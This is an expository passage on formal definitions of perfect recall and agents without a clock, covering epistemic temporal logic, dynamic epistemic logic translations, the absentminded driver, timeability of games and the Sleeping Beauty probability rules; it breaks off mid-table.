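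In the remaining case, the agent is at the empty history and considers some h' possible. Let X be its information set at the start, and let k be the shortest stage of h' that belongs to X. By introspection, h' ~ k. Applying the history condition step by step back through h' shows that at each stage of h' the agent considers some stage of k possible. That stage must also extend a member of X, and the only stage of k that does so is k itself. The agent therefore considers k possible at every stage of h', so its information set is X throughout, and its collapsed experience is the same as at the empty history.

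Witzel's own proof, which uses the S5 closure, misses pairs of histories that share an information set even though the agent does not consider either one possible at the other, such as t and tt for the guard who is certain of the wrong time. The theorem is still correct, as the induction shows.

However, the local condition can be stricter than the other two combined. An example is the podcast logic of Balbiani and colleagues with one listener and one episode. The episode comes out (s), and then the listener hears it (r). Until she hears it, she is certain that there is no episode, so [empty] = [s] = {empty} and [sr] = {sr}. She has forgotten nothing, and she satisfies the experience and history conditions. But she fails the local condition at the step from s to sr because she never considered it possible that an episode was out and she had not yet heard it.

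Witzel states his theorem as an equivalence between full perfect recall and the local condition, but only because he counts the local condition as part of full perfect recall.

### A watch that is an hour fast

In a forest, the local condition no longer implies the experience condition, even for introspective agents. Suppose a guard trusts his watch completely and his shift ends when it shows three o'clock. In two of the trees, the shift starts at midnight, but the watch is accurate in the first and shows one o'clock at the start of the shift in the second.

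The guard with the fast watch is certain at the start that he is one hour into the accurate shift. After an hour he is certain that he is two hours into it, and so on. Each belief extends the previous one by one event, so the local condition holds. At the start it holds trivially, because there is no earlier belief to compare. But if he were one hour into the accurate shift, he would have seen his watch show midnight. He has no such experience, so the experience condition fails.

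Now add a third tree, in which the shift starts at one o'clock and the watch is accurate, and suppose that the guard with the fast watch is certain that he is in this tree. He is still wrong about the time of day, but he no longer believes there was an hour that he does not remember, and both conditions hold.

Witzel's language cannot express this difference, because its operators refer only to what the agent considers possible and what can happen next. The start of the one o'clock shift therefore satisfies the same formulas as the point one hour into the accurate midnight shift, if the same atomic statements hold at both. Any formula valid in the model with three trees is also valid in the model with two, although only the model with three has perfect recall. Witzel uses this kind of argument to prove that perfect recall is not definable on introspective forests. It is definable on S5 forests,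 because S5 rules out beliefs like those of the guard with the fast watch.

We can still use the local condition if we add an assumption about how each tree begins. Witzel calls a forest initially synchronous if, whenever an agent at the start of a tree considers some history possible, it also considers the start of that history's tree possible. The agent therefore allows for the possibility that no time has passed. It may also consider later histories possible, and it may lose track of time right after the start, so the assumption does not give it a clock.

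In the model with two trees, the guard with the fast watch violates this assumption. He considers it possible that he is an hour into the accurate shift, but not that he is just starting it. On introspective, initially synchronous forests, the local condition again implies the experience condition. By introspection, the agent has the same information set at both starting points, so the argument for a single tree applies to the tree that contains h'.

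### The agent's view and the modeller's view

Outside S5, the choice between the conditions depends on what information the agent can access. To exclude e2e3 in model (c), the agent must remember its past information sets and know which ones it would have had on the way to e2e3. To notice the gap in model (d), the agent must know that the world can reach e2e3 only through e2, and remember that it never considered e2 possible.

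A program could keep a log of all its earlier states without storing any model of how its environment develops. The experience condition suits such a program better. The history or local condition better suits a program that stores such a model and its latest estimate of the situation, but keeps no log.

Witzel concludes that the right definition of perfect recall depends on the situation being modelled, because ETL leaves open whether trees and information sets are part of the agent's own reasoning or only part of the modeller's description. In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) points out a related assumption that logicians have tended to overlook in epistemic logic generally: the standard models presuppose a form of common knowledge of the model itself.

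The distinction also affects the perception of time. Dégremont and colleagues point out that if a model is an agent's own reasoning engine, the agent must somehow notice an event to update the model, even if the update leaves its beliefs about the world unchanged. If the model belongs to an outside observer, the observer can record an event that the agent does not notice.

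## Whether logics of information update assume a clock

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) describes how events such as announcements and private messages change what agents know. It has no operators for time, so we must translate its models into trees of histories before we can ask whether its agents have a clock. In 2009, van Benthem and colleagues published a theorem about one translation, and other logicians took it to show that DEL agents must have a clock. They confused a property of the translation with a property of the logic. Defining perfect recall as wsPR made this mistake harder to see.

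### Product update

A DEL model consists of possible worlds, the facts at each world and, for each agent, a relation between the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. An event model has the same structure, with events in place of worlds. Each event also has a precondition, which must be true at a world for the event to happen there. Product update combines the two into a new model:

1. Pair each world w with each event e whose precondition is true at w. The pair we is the world w after e has happened.
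2. An agent cannot tell we from w'e' exactly if it could not tell w from w' and cannot tell e from e'.
3. The facts at we are the facts at w.

For example, suppose Anne does not know whether p is true, so she considers two worlds possible. A public announcement of p is a single event with the precondition p. Only the world where p is true has a successor, so Anne knows p after the update.

Repeated updates produce a forest in which each starting world is the root of a tree and each update adds a layer. A protocol determines which sequences of events can follow each starting world. Van Benthem and colleagues treat two histories as indistinguishable only if they are in the same layer and product update links them there. They prove that an ETL model arises in this way if and only if it has four properties: synchronicity, wsPR, "no miracles" and propositional stability. "No miracles" means that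 if an agent cannot tell the results of two events apart in one case, it cannot do so in any case where it could not tell the earlier histories apart. The theorem requires this only among histories connected by the agents' uncertainty. Propositional stability means that events never change the basic facts.

Three of these properties come from product update. The second step gives wsPR, because agents confuse two resulting worlds only if they confused the worlds those came from. It also gives no miracles, because agents who confused the earlier worlds and also confuse the events must confuse the results. The third step gives propositional stability. Synchronicity comes instead from the translation, which stipulates that agents can always tell a world from its successor. Product update doesn't settle this, because the two worlds belong to different models.

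### A second translation

Van Benthem and colleagues wrote that their theorem describes the type of agent that dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) presupposes. In 2009, Renne, Sack and Yap made the stronger claim that the theorem "showed that standard Dynamic Epistemic Logic necessarily satisfies synchronicity". Dégremont and colleagues quote this claim and reply that another translation of the same logic gives agents without a clock.

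The simplest example has one world *w* and one event *e* that can always happen. The update produces a single world *we* with the same facts, so in the DEL model the agent's knowledge is the same before and after. The first translation puts *w* and *we* in different layers, so the agent knows afterwards that something has happened, which nothing in the DEL model represents.

The second translation starts from the same forest and adds links between layers. If an event leaves an agent's knowledge unchanged, both about the facts and about what other agents know, the agent cannot tell the history before the event from the history after it. The translation then adds further links to make the relation an equivalence relation again. In the example, the histories w and we become indistinguishable, so the model is asynchronous.

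The added links join only histories at which the agent already had the same knowledge. The two translations therefore agree on everything the agents know about the facts and one another, and differ only in whether the agents notice that time has passed.

DEL's axioms include the principle that if an event would lead an agent to consider φ possible, the agent already considers it possible that some event leads to φ. This principle does not require agents to have a clock, although it has the same form as ◇Lp → L◇p, which forces synchronous perfect recall in ETL. The ETL formula has this effect only if p can be true at one moment and false at the next, and facts in DEL never change. Under the second translation, the DEL principle remains true for every φ about facts and knowledge, even though the agents have no clock.

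### Did i notice that j learned something?

The second example of Dégremont and colleagues has two agents, i and j, and four worlds. Agent i cannot tell any of the worlds apart, while agent j can tell them all apart except w2 and w3. In the event model, either j learns that p is true (e1) or nothing happens (e2). Only j can tell these events apart.

| World | Is p true? | Does j know whether p is true? | After e1 | After e2 |
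|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | yes | e1 cannot happen | j still knows |
| w2 | yes | no | j now knows | j still does not know |
| w3 | no | no | e1 cannot happen | j still does not know |
| w4 | yes | yes | j still knows | j still knows |

The update produces six worlds, and i considers all of them possible. But they represent the same four combinations as before: p is true or false, and j knows which or does not. Since i already considered all four possible, i's knowledge has not changed.

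Under the first translation, i knows after the event that something may have been said to j and that one step has passed. Under the second, i cannot distinguish any of the ten histories, four before the event and six after it. Dégremont and colleagues consider the first translation more appropriate if i can see but not hear j talking to someone who knows whether p is true, and the second better if i cannot see the conversation. The event model is the same in both situations, so DEL alone does not determine which translation to use.

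### Perfect recall without synchronicity

Agents have perfect recall under both translations. Under the first, product update never makes an agent confuse two histories whose earlier stages it could tell apart. The second adds links between a history h and its continuation he, and each link merges two information sets. Experiences that matched before the merger still match when we replace both sets with the merged one. The experience of he now ends with the merged set twice, so it matches the experience of h once we collapse the repetition.

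wsPR, however, does not survive. Renne, Sack and Yap (2015), in *Logics of temporal-epistemic actions*, describe an agent who hears a public announcement of p twice. The first announcement teaches the agent p, so the agent notices it. The second teaches it nothing, so under the second translation the agent cannot tell whether there has been one announcement or two. wsPR does not allow this, because under it an agent that has noticed one event must notice every later one. Anyone who defines perfect recall as wsPR would conclude that this agent has forgotten something, and that DEL agents need a clock to have perfect recall. Dégremont and colleagues say that their work on the translation led to Witzel's separate study of the definitions.

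They also state a theorem that characterises the second translation by a list of properties. The list is the same as the one for the first translation, except that "no pure time perception" replaces synchronicity. This property means that an agent does not notice an event that leaves its knowledge of the facts and of other agents unchanged. Both lists include perfect recall in the form of the history condition, propositional stability, synchronous grounding, and a weaker version of no miracles that applies only to events the agent notices. Both also require that an event the agent does not notice leaves its knowledge unchanged.

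The weaker version is needed because of cases like w4, where j already knows p. j learns nothing from e1 or e2 there, so j notices neither and cannot tell them apart afterwards. At w2, j can tell them apart because j learns from e1 that p is true.

But even the weaker version can fail. Suppose an agent does not know whether p is true. Either event x or event y happens, and then someone announces p. The agent can tell x from y in the event model, but neither event changes what it knows about p. Under the second translation, the agent therefore does not notice the first event and cannot tell whether it was x or y. After the announcement, it can tell which one happened, even though the announcement was only about p, because the translation takes the links in the last layer from the original forest, where x and y were distinguishable.

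The theorem is false as stated, because this model comes from the translation but lacks one of the listed properties. The proof overlooks the case in which only the added links connect two histories. We can avoid the problem in this example by building the forest one layer at a time and applying each update to the links already added. The error does not affect the reply to the 2009 reading, which needs only an asynchronous translation that preserves perfect recall.

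### Choosing who hears the clock

The two translations are extremes, and a modeller may want something in between, so Dégremont and colleagues add a clock-tick function to DEL. For each starting world, sequence of past events and next event, the function lists the agents who will notice that time has passed even if their knowledge otherwise stays the same. The translation then adds links between layers only for the other agents. The result is the first translation if the list always contains every agent, and the second if it is always empty.

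In the example with i and j, the modeller lists i if and only if i can see the conversation. An event with no content can let some agents keep track of time while the others lose track. The function can also ensure that agents notice their own actions, by listing each agent whenever that agent acts.

### Unnoticed events must already have seemed possible

Dégremont and colleagues concede that S5 severely limits the asynchronous models they can obtain. If an agent does not notice an event, it must already have considered the event's consequences possible.

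We can see this by removing w1 and w4 from their example, so that i is initially certain that j does not know whether p is true. If j then learns p at w2, i comes to consider it possible that j knows p. Under either translation, i therefore notices that time has passed, because i's knowledge has changed, even if i is in another city. No other S5 translation could avoid this. If i did not notice the event, i could not tell w2 from w2e1. By symmetry, i would already have considered w2e1 possible at w2, which contradicts i's initial certainty because j knows p at w2e1.

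With or without a clock-tick function, this method also cannot represent the guard without a watch, who remembers whether the bell has rung. He cannot tell b from tb, so the translation would have to connect these histories by a chain of links, each either within a layer or between a history and its immediate continuation. Such a chain would require him to confuse b with t or not to notice the bell, and he does neither. DEL can therefore describe agents without a clock, but this translation does not produce all of those with perfect recall.

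The logic of pooled knowledge by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois keeps S5, so its agents always allow for exchanges they have not noticed. Cath, for example, considers it possible from the start that Anne and Bill have already pooled their knowledge. To represent this, the logic evaluates statements at a world together with the sequence of past exchanges. This invalidates an axiom of the synchronous version, because Cath knows that after Anne and Bill pool their knowledge, Anne will know q, but once they have pooled it, Cath still does not know that Anne knows q. In the podcast logic of Balbiani and colleagues, which gives up S5, an agent can miss a message it never considered possible.

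Dégremont and colleagues also suggest adding plausibility orderings to the translation. If an event leaves an agent's beliefs unchanged, the agent could consider it most plausible that nothing has happened. Two agents could then hold opposite beliefs about whether an event took place.

### Putting time into the update

Renne and colleagues represent time within the models. An additional relation connects each world to the world one step earlier, and a similar relation orders the events in an event model. One type of event merely copies the initial model, so the situation before the update remains as the past. The time at a world is the number of steps back to the beginning. A single update can therefore advance the time by one step, by several or not at all.

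In one of their examples, someone publicly announces p and then tells only b that q is true. Agent a cannot tell the situation after the first step from the situation after the second, so after both steps a is unsure whether one or two have passed. In a variant, b learns p and q in the same step. Agent a again learns p but not q, and considers it possible that b knows both. But a now knows that only one step has passed, whereas in the first version a considers it possible that b learned p before q.

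This gives the modeller direct control over time, but the definition of perfect recall that Renne and colleagues use still assumes a clock. Like sPR, it steps back exactly one event from both the actual situation and the one the agent considers possible. Agent a fails it in the first version. After the second step, a considers it possible that only the first has happened. Stepping back one event from that possibility leads to the initial situation, which a had already ruled out on hearing p. Yet a has forgotten nothing, since the message to b did not change a's information set.

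In a footnote, they state that perfect recall in this sense is equivalent to synchronicity if every world has a single, finite past. The guard who has a watch but forgets when the bell rang is a counterexample, because he is synchronous but does not meet their definition of perfect recall.

They do not know whether their updates can reproduce all those of Dégremont and colleagues. The second translation adds a link only if an agent's knowledge has stayed the same, and their event models cannot make links depend on such a condition directly.

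### Turning asynchronous models into synchronous ones

In *Synchronizing Diachronic Uncertainty* (2011), Isaac and Hoshi observe that an agent who is uncertain about the time is still uncertain at a particular moment. They therefore distinguish models of what can happen in the world from models of the information states an agent can go through. In the second kind, they require all histories in an information set to have the same length.

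To turn an asynchronous model into a synchronous one, the construction relabels the events so that each occurs only once, removes every link between different times, and adds copies of the histories the agent considers possible at each time. Suppose a model has one world *w* and one event *e*, and the agent cannot tell *w* from *we*, the history in which *e* has happened. In the synchronous version, the first layer contains *w* and a copy of *we*. Each has two successors in the second layer, one corresponding to *w* and one to *we*. At both times the agent is unsure whether *e* has happened, but all the possibilities it compares are now in the same layer.

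Isaac and Hoshi prove that if we identify the copies with their originals, the agent goes through the same sequence of information sets in both models, repetitions included. Statements built from facts using "and", "or", "the agent knows that" and "at some point in the future" also remain true. Statements about everything that will happen can become false. For example, the agent in the original model knows that once *e* has happened, it will always have happened. This is false in the synchronous version, because a copy of *w* can follow a copy of *we*.

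After the transformation, the agent still does not know whether e has happened, because each copy keeps the facts of its original. The length of a history in the new model is the number of the agent's successive states, including repetitions that the agent cannot count. A model can therefore satisfy the formal definition of synchronicity even though its agent is as uncertain about the time as before.

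## Memory and time in games

Game theorists defined perfect recall decades before computer scientists and logicians did, and their definition requires more of a player than losing no information. Harold Kuhn introduced the property in 1953 for extensive-form games, which are trees where each branching point belongs to a player or to chance. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger quote his explanation that a player with perfect recall is "allowed by the rules of the game" to remember everything she knew and every choice she made at her earlier moves.

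### Remembering one's own choices

Kuhn defines perfect recall in terms of strategies, which are complete plans that fix a choice at each of a player's information sets. Any plan that allows the player to reach an information set must allow her to reach every position in that set. If it allowed her to reach only some of them, she could rule out the others by remembering what she had done.

The later textbook definition by Osborne and Rubinstein, from which van Benthem derived synchronous perfect recall, looks more like the experience condition. A player's experience at a position is the sequence of information sets at which she has moved and the action she took at each. She has perfect recall if any two positions in the same information set give her the same experience. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the two definitions are equivalent, even in games that may never end.

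Unlike Witzel's epistemic experience, this sequence includes the player's actions, keeps repetitions, and leaves out the times when she is not moving. An agent can therefore satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

Battigalli and Generoso (2021) describe one such agent in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*. Alice leaves home and no longer knows whether she locked the door. Her information sets are {empty} before she leaves and {lock, not} afterwards. Both histories in the second set give the epistemic experience {empty} {lock, not}, so the experience condition holds. Alice doesn't satisfy Kuhn's definition, because the plan to lock the door leads to only one of the two positions. In the model, she never knows that she has locked the door, so by the epistemic definition she has nothing to forget. If we add a moment right after she acts, when she still knows what she has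 done, the experience condition fails too.

In another of their examples, Chloe picks either Ann or Bob to move next, and Dave moves last. Dave sees whom Chloe picks but has forgotten it by his turn. He still satisfies Kuhn's definition, because it covers only a player's own turns and Dave has just one. He fails the experience condition, which covers every moment.

Witzel leaves actions out of his definitions because ETL does not specify which agent performs an event, but he notes that a modeller can separately require agents to observe their own actions. With that requirement, the experience condition implies Kuhn's definition. Suppose that every choice takes the player out of her current information set, that different choices at a set never lead to the same next set, and that a set containing one of her turns contains only her turns. At two positions she cannot distinguish, her collapsed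 experiences are identical. Whenever these experiences go from a set A, where she moves, to a set B, she must have made the same choice at A in both cases, because only one choice there leads to B. She has therefore made the same choices at the same sets in the same order.

### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell which one it is, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

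A driver on a highway cannot tell the first intersection from the second. If c is the event of continuing past the first, his information set is {empty, c}, where "empty" means that nothing has happened yet. He goes through this set twice if he continues. Piccione and Rubinstein call this inability to distinguish two positions on the same path absentmindedness. Kuhn's definition of a game excluded such cases, but Hillas and Kvasov report in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall* that Isbell dropped this restriction in 1957.

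By the game-theoretic definition, the driver has imperfect recall. His experience at the first intersection is just the information set, but at the second it is the information set, the action "continue" and the information set again. Leaving out the action does not help him, since one entry still differs from two. But if we also collapse repetitions, the two experiences are identical, and he satisfies the experience condition. He also satisfies the history condition, because continuing does not change what he considers possible. (We can assume that he learns where he is once he has left the highway or passed both exits.)

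The epistemic verdict reflects the intuition that an agent can forget only what its state once recorded. Passing the first intersection leaves no trace in the driver's state, so he is like the guard who does not notice a silent hour. Piccione and Rubinstein instead describe the driver as losing the information that he has already made a choice, which fits the intuition behind the game-theoretic verdict that people know what they are choosing when they choose it.

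Whether the driver satisfies the experience and history conditions depends on how we draw the tree. The current tree shows nothing between the two intersections. Suppose we add the open road, and the driver can tell whether he is on the road or at an intersection. His states are then road, intersection, road, intersection. Like the agent watching the lamp, he returns to a state he has left, so he fails both conditions. He satisfies them only if reaching the second intersection is, for him, just like never having left the first, which is hard to believe of a real driver.

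Halpern (2002), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, similarly objects that drawing an information set as an ellipse around two positions does not explain why the player cannot tell them apart. In an example he takes from Piccione and Rubinstein, a player sees the result of a chance move and later forgets it. If she can change her plan after seeing the result, and remembers which plan she is following, she can later work out the result from the plan. Halpern therefore wants modellers to specify the player's local state first and derive the information sets from it.

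For games, he suggests that the local state could be the information set. The driver would then have perfect recall under the definition that Halpern and colleagues use for distributed systems, because that definition ignores repetitions. But Halpern's 1997 paper on the driver apparently placed his problem in a class with "partial recall", according to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997).

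Whether a theorem holds can depend on which definition of perfect recall is used. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, independently, his expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). Never exiting gives 1 and always exiting gives 0, but continuing with probability 2/3 gives 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that a single decision maker who is not absentminded never gains by randomising. The result therefore applies to every decision maker with perfect recall in Kuhn's sense, but not to everyone who satisfies the experience condition. The driver in the original tree satisfies that condition and still gains by randomising.

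### Why the driver changes his mind

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. In the bar, his best plan is to continue at both intersections. When he reaches one, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting has an expected payoff of 2, the average of 0 and 4. So he now wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an intersection.

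The conflict remains even if he can randomise. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore find it natural for him to assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he can now choose a new probability for the rest of the journey, he does best to continue with probability 1/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver controls only what he does at the present intersection. If we hold his behaviour at the other one fixed, continuing and exiting both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Lipman describes another approach, in which the driver assumes that whatever he decides now will also apply later. The only consistent plan is then to exit with probability 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, this plan has a lower expected payoff than the original. In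 their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the game tree does not determine which of these assumptions is right. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle raises a similar problem about probability at indistinguishable moments.

### Order and counting

One component of perfect recall in games seems to refer to time. In *Recall in extensive form games* (1999), Ritzberger divides perfect recall into an ordering of information sets, not forgetting what one knew, and not forgetting what one did. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe the three parts as independent, and say the ordering gives past, present and future an unambiguous meaning for each player. If a player can move at information set A and later at information set B, she cannot, in another play, move at B and later at A. In an earlier working paper, *Perfect Recall* (1997), Ritzberger argues that rationality does not imply this ordering, and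 so does not imply perfect recall.

The guard without a watch has the ordering but no clock. Every other agent without a clock that satisfies the experience condition under S5 also has the ordering. To see why, suppose such an agent went through A and then B in one history, and through B and then A in another. Its experience on reaching B would have to be the same in both histories, so in the second it would already have been in A. It would then return to A after leaving it, which is impossible.

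Kuhn's definition does, however, let players count their own moves. Because the definition keeps repetitions, all positions in an information set must come after the same number of moves by that player. Like the thread that counts only its own steps, she doesn't know how many moves the others have made. The driver can't count even his own moves. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) describes absentmindedness as forgetting both one's history and the number of actions one has played, and distinguishes it from forgetting which action one chose.

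In Bonanno's characterisation, perfect recall requires a player to remember both what she did and what she knew. Alice does not remember her past actions, so she fails the first requirement. A player who sees a card and later forgets it fails the second, even if she remembers everything she did.

If players remember their past knowledge at every position in a game, not just on their own turns, they can also keep track of time. *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* shows that players can have this extended memory only in von Neumann games, where all of a player's decision positions in the same information set have the same number of predecessors. In these games, each player knows how many moves have been made whenever it is her turn.

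The history condition also covers all positions, but a game can satisfy it without being a von Neumann game. Suppose that chance decides whether Bill moves once or twice before Anne, who sleeps until her turn and never learns how often he moved. One of her information sets contains every position at which she is asleep, and another contains those at which she has just woken. Every position in the second set extends one in the first, so the history condition holds when she wakes. It also holds while she sleeps, because her information set does not change. Anne forgets nothing, yet this is not a von Neumann game. The extended form of memory is therefore a stronger requirement than the history condition.

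### The rules of the game and the player's memory

Battigalli and Generoso argue that the rules of a game should be described independently of the people who play it, which they call the separation principle. Game theorists already follow it for preferences, since the rules of an auction do not specify how much risk each bidder will accept. But information sets can combine the effects of the rules with those of a player's memory. For example, Alice has forgotten whether she locked the door, and the rules provide no reminder. Both facts explain why she does not know, but her information set does not separate them. Battigalli and Generoso also object to Kuhn's phrase about what the rules allow a player to remember, since it is not clear how rules could stop anyone from remembering.

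They propose to describe the flow of information instead of the stock. The rules specify which message each player receives after each stage, and a separate description of the player specifies what she retains. Chess shows the difference:

| Form of chess | What the players receive |
|---|---|
| Friendly game without notes | The latest move and the resulting position |
| Tournament or online game | The latest move, the position and a record of all earlier moves |
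| Blind chess | The latest move only |

Players learn every move when it happens in all three forms, so players with perfect memory who can work out the consequences would have the same information about the moves in each. A player who forgets earlier moves can look them up only in the tournament or online game.

If players have perfect memory, the information sets that result from such rules satisfy Kuhn's definition. Conversely, any information sets that satisfy it can arise from some rules and players with perfect memory. Other information sets, including the driver's, can arise from suitable rules and players with limited memory. Different combinations of rules and memory can produce the same information sets, so one cannot always infer a player's memory from the game tree.

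This argument for treating memory as a trait of the agent does not depend on any view about clocks, though it leaves a natural place for them. Battigalli and Generoso begin with multistage games, in which each message reveals which stage has just ended. Their definition of these games separates the condition that players know the stage from perfect recall, so the rules can provide information about time even though memory belongs to the player.

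The driver illustrates the same division. Numbered exit signs would get him home, for a payoff of 4, without improving his memory. A watch would do the same if he knew when he would reach each intersection. Without signs, he could also get home by remembering whether he had already passed an exit. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* measures how much a player gains from perfect recall when the game is otherwise unchanged. The driver's payoff rises from 4/3 to 4, but in general the gain has no upper limit.

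### Games that a clock would spoil

Some games with perfect recall can be played as specified only if the players cannot sense time. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) shows that, however such a game is run, players with a clock would get information that the rules withhold.

In the simplest example, a coin toss decides which of two players, Anne and Bill, goes first. Each in turn guesses whether she or he is first, and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Neither sees the coin or the other's guess, so each has a single information set, which contains both positions where the player is first and positions where the player is second. Whatever they do, each has an expected payoff of 1/2.

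Both players have perfect recall, trivially so under Kuhn's definition because each moves only once. They can also satisfy the experience condition at every moment. Anne waits, then hears the question, and then remembers her answer, whether she is first or second.

Suppose the game starts at noon, the first player guesses at one o'clock and the second at two o'clock, and both know this schedule. A player with a watch knows the right answer and always receives 1. No other fixed schedule solves the problem. For the time to reveal nothing, Anne and Bill must each guess at the same time in every game, regardless of who goes first. But Anne's time would then have to be earlier than Bill's when she goes first and later than his when he does, which is impossible.

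The players could avoid this by guessing simultaneously. Jakobsen and colleagues rule this out by changing the game slightly so that the second player guesses only if the first guessed correctly. The organiser then has to know the first answer before asking the second player.

Random schedules cannot completely hide the order of the guesses. If the time revealed nothing about the order, Anne's guessing time would have the same probability distribution whether she guessed first or second, and so would Bill's. Their average times would then also be the same in both cases. But the second guess comes at least one unit of time after the first, so Anne's average would have to be earlier than Bill's when she guesses first and later when she guesses second, which is impossible if neither average changes.

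The organiser can still hide the order from the players almost completely. Suppose there are N possible times. The organiser picks a whole number i from 1 to N − 1 at random, asks the first player at time i and asks the second at time i + 1. A player learns the order only if asked at time 1 or time N. At any other time, the player is still equally likely to be first or second. With N = 101, neither player learns anything about the order in 98% of games, and a player's chance of guessing it correctly rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

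To test whether a game has an exact timing, meaning a schedule that reveals nothing, we shrink each information set to a single point and keep an arrow wherever a move leads from one set to another. An exact timing exists if and only if no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. In the guessing game, one arrow leads from Anne's set to Bill's and another leads back, so there is no exact timing. Each player's own information sets are ordered as Ritzberger requires, but no single order fits both players.

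Exact timing does not require players to know how many moves there have been. If Anne guesses only when the coin shows heads, and always before Bill, the organiser can reserve one o'clock for her and two o'clock for him. Bill cannot tell from his watch whether Anne has guessed. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) interprets timeability more strictly, as players knowing the number of actions so far, and notes that this excludes absentmindedness.

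Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game with perfect recall has approximate timings that reveal as little as we like, but these can take an extremely long time. Suppose three players are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and take turns in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2. They must not find out their own numbers. The player with number 2 waits while both others take both their turns, so a long interval between her turns suggests to her that she has that number. To hide this, the organiser has to vary the intervals over an enormous range.

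One measure of the information that leaks is how much the probabilities of what a player sees on her watch can differ between positions she should not be able to distinguish. To keep this difference to at most 1%, the game must sometimes last at least 2⁵⁰ units of time, which is about 36 million years at one second per unit. For more complicated games, the required time grows as a tower of exponentials, and no tower of fixed height is enough for all games.

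Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that games without an exact timing cannot model any real strategic situation. This is too strong, because their proof assumes that the players can sense time. A program that runs only when it receives a question, has no access to a clock and keeps a record of its answers could play the guessing game exactly as specified. Jakobsen and colleagues also mention poker programs whose memory the organisers erase so that the programs can play the same hands again from the other side. Human players' memories cannot be erased in this way, so a pair of them usually plays against two copies of the program in separate rooms. Whether someone can run a game as specified depends on the players' memory and sense of time as well as on the game's rules.

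## Probability for an agent who remembers but does not know the time

After the bell, the guard without a watch considers several times possible. How probable should he consider each? Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein discussed in 1997 and Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how probable should she consider heads?

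"Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026).

Halpern argues that the Sleeping Beauty problem is about asynchrony, because Beauty does not know what day it is. The drug makes it look like a problem about forgetting.

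### One model for two stories

Halpern's simplest model has two runs, each with probability 1/2. Beauty's local state is b before the experiment, w when she is awake during it, and a afterwards:

| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | b | w | a | |
| Tails | b | w | w | a |

When Beauty wakes up, her information set contains three points: time 1 after heads, time 1 after tails and time 2 after tails. The model is therefore asynchronous. Yet Beauty has perfect recall in it, because both runs give the sequence b, w, a once we collapse repetitions.

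The model credits Beauty with perfect recall even when a drug has just erased her memory, but only because it leaves out the time she spends asleep. This seems odd, so Halpern tells a second story that fits the same two runs but in which the agent forgets nothing. She knows that someone has tossed a coin, but she does not notice time passing. She hears that the experiment is over after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if it landed tails. Until then, she faces the same question as Beauty.

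### Two ways to assign probabilities

The coin toss determines the probability of each run, but Beauty needs probabilities for the points in her information set. If an agent has a clock, each run contributes at most one point to an information set, so we give each point the probability of its run and rescale the results to add up to 1. Without a clock, a run may contribute several points, and there are two natural ways to assign the probabilities.

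The sharing rule, which Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle, divides a run's probability among all the points on it but does not fix how large each point's share is. The copying rule, which generalises Elga's solution, gives every point the full probability of its run. In both cases, we then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Let Pr(r) be the probability of run r, and let n(r) be the number of points it contributes to the information set. The agent's probability for r is then:

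Sharing: Pr(r) / Σ Pr(r′)

Copying: n(r)Pr(r) / Σ n(r′)Pr(r′)

Both sums range over all runs r′ that pass through the information set. For Beauty, the heads run has one point in that set and the tails run has two. The sharing rule gives heads probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, and the copying rule gives it probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

If every possible run contributes the same number of points, n cancels out and the two rules give the same probabilities. Halpern proves that this is the only case in which they do, setting aside runs with probability 0. A clock limits each run to one point, so the rules always give the same probabilities for an agent with a clock, even if the agent is forgetful.

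Without a clock, the disagreement can be extreme. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, and the researchers wake Beauty once after heads but 9,900 times after tails. When she wakes, she remains 99% sure of heads under the sharing rule but becomes 99% sure of tails under the copying rule.

The rules also disagree about the guard without a watch, who has not taken any drugs. Suppose his three possible shifts, tt, tb and bt, are equally likely. We count the moments of each shift at which he has or has not yet heard the bell, including the start:

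| Shift | Moments before the bell | Moments after the bell | Sharing, before | Sharing, after | Copying, before | Copying, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tt | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| tb | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| bt | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

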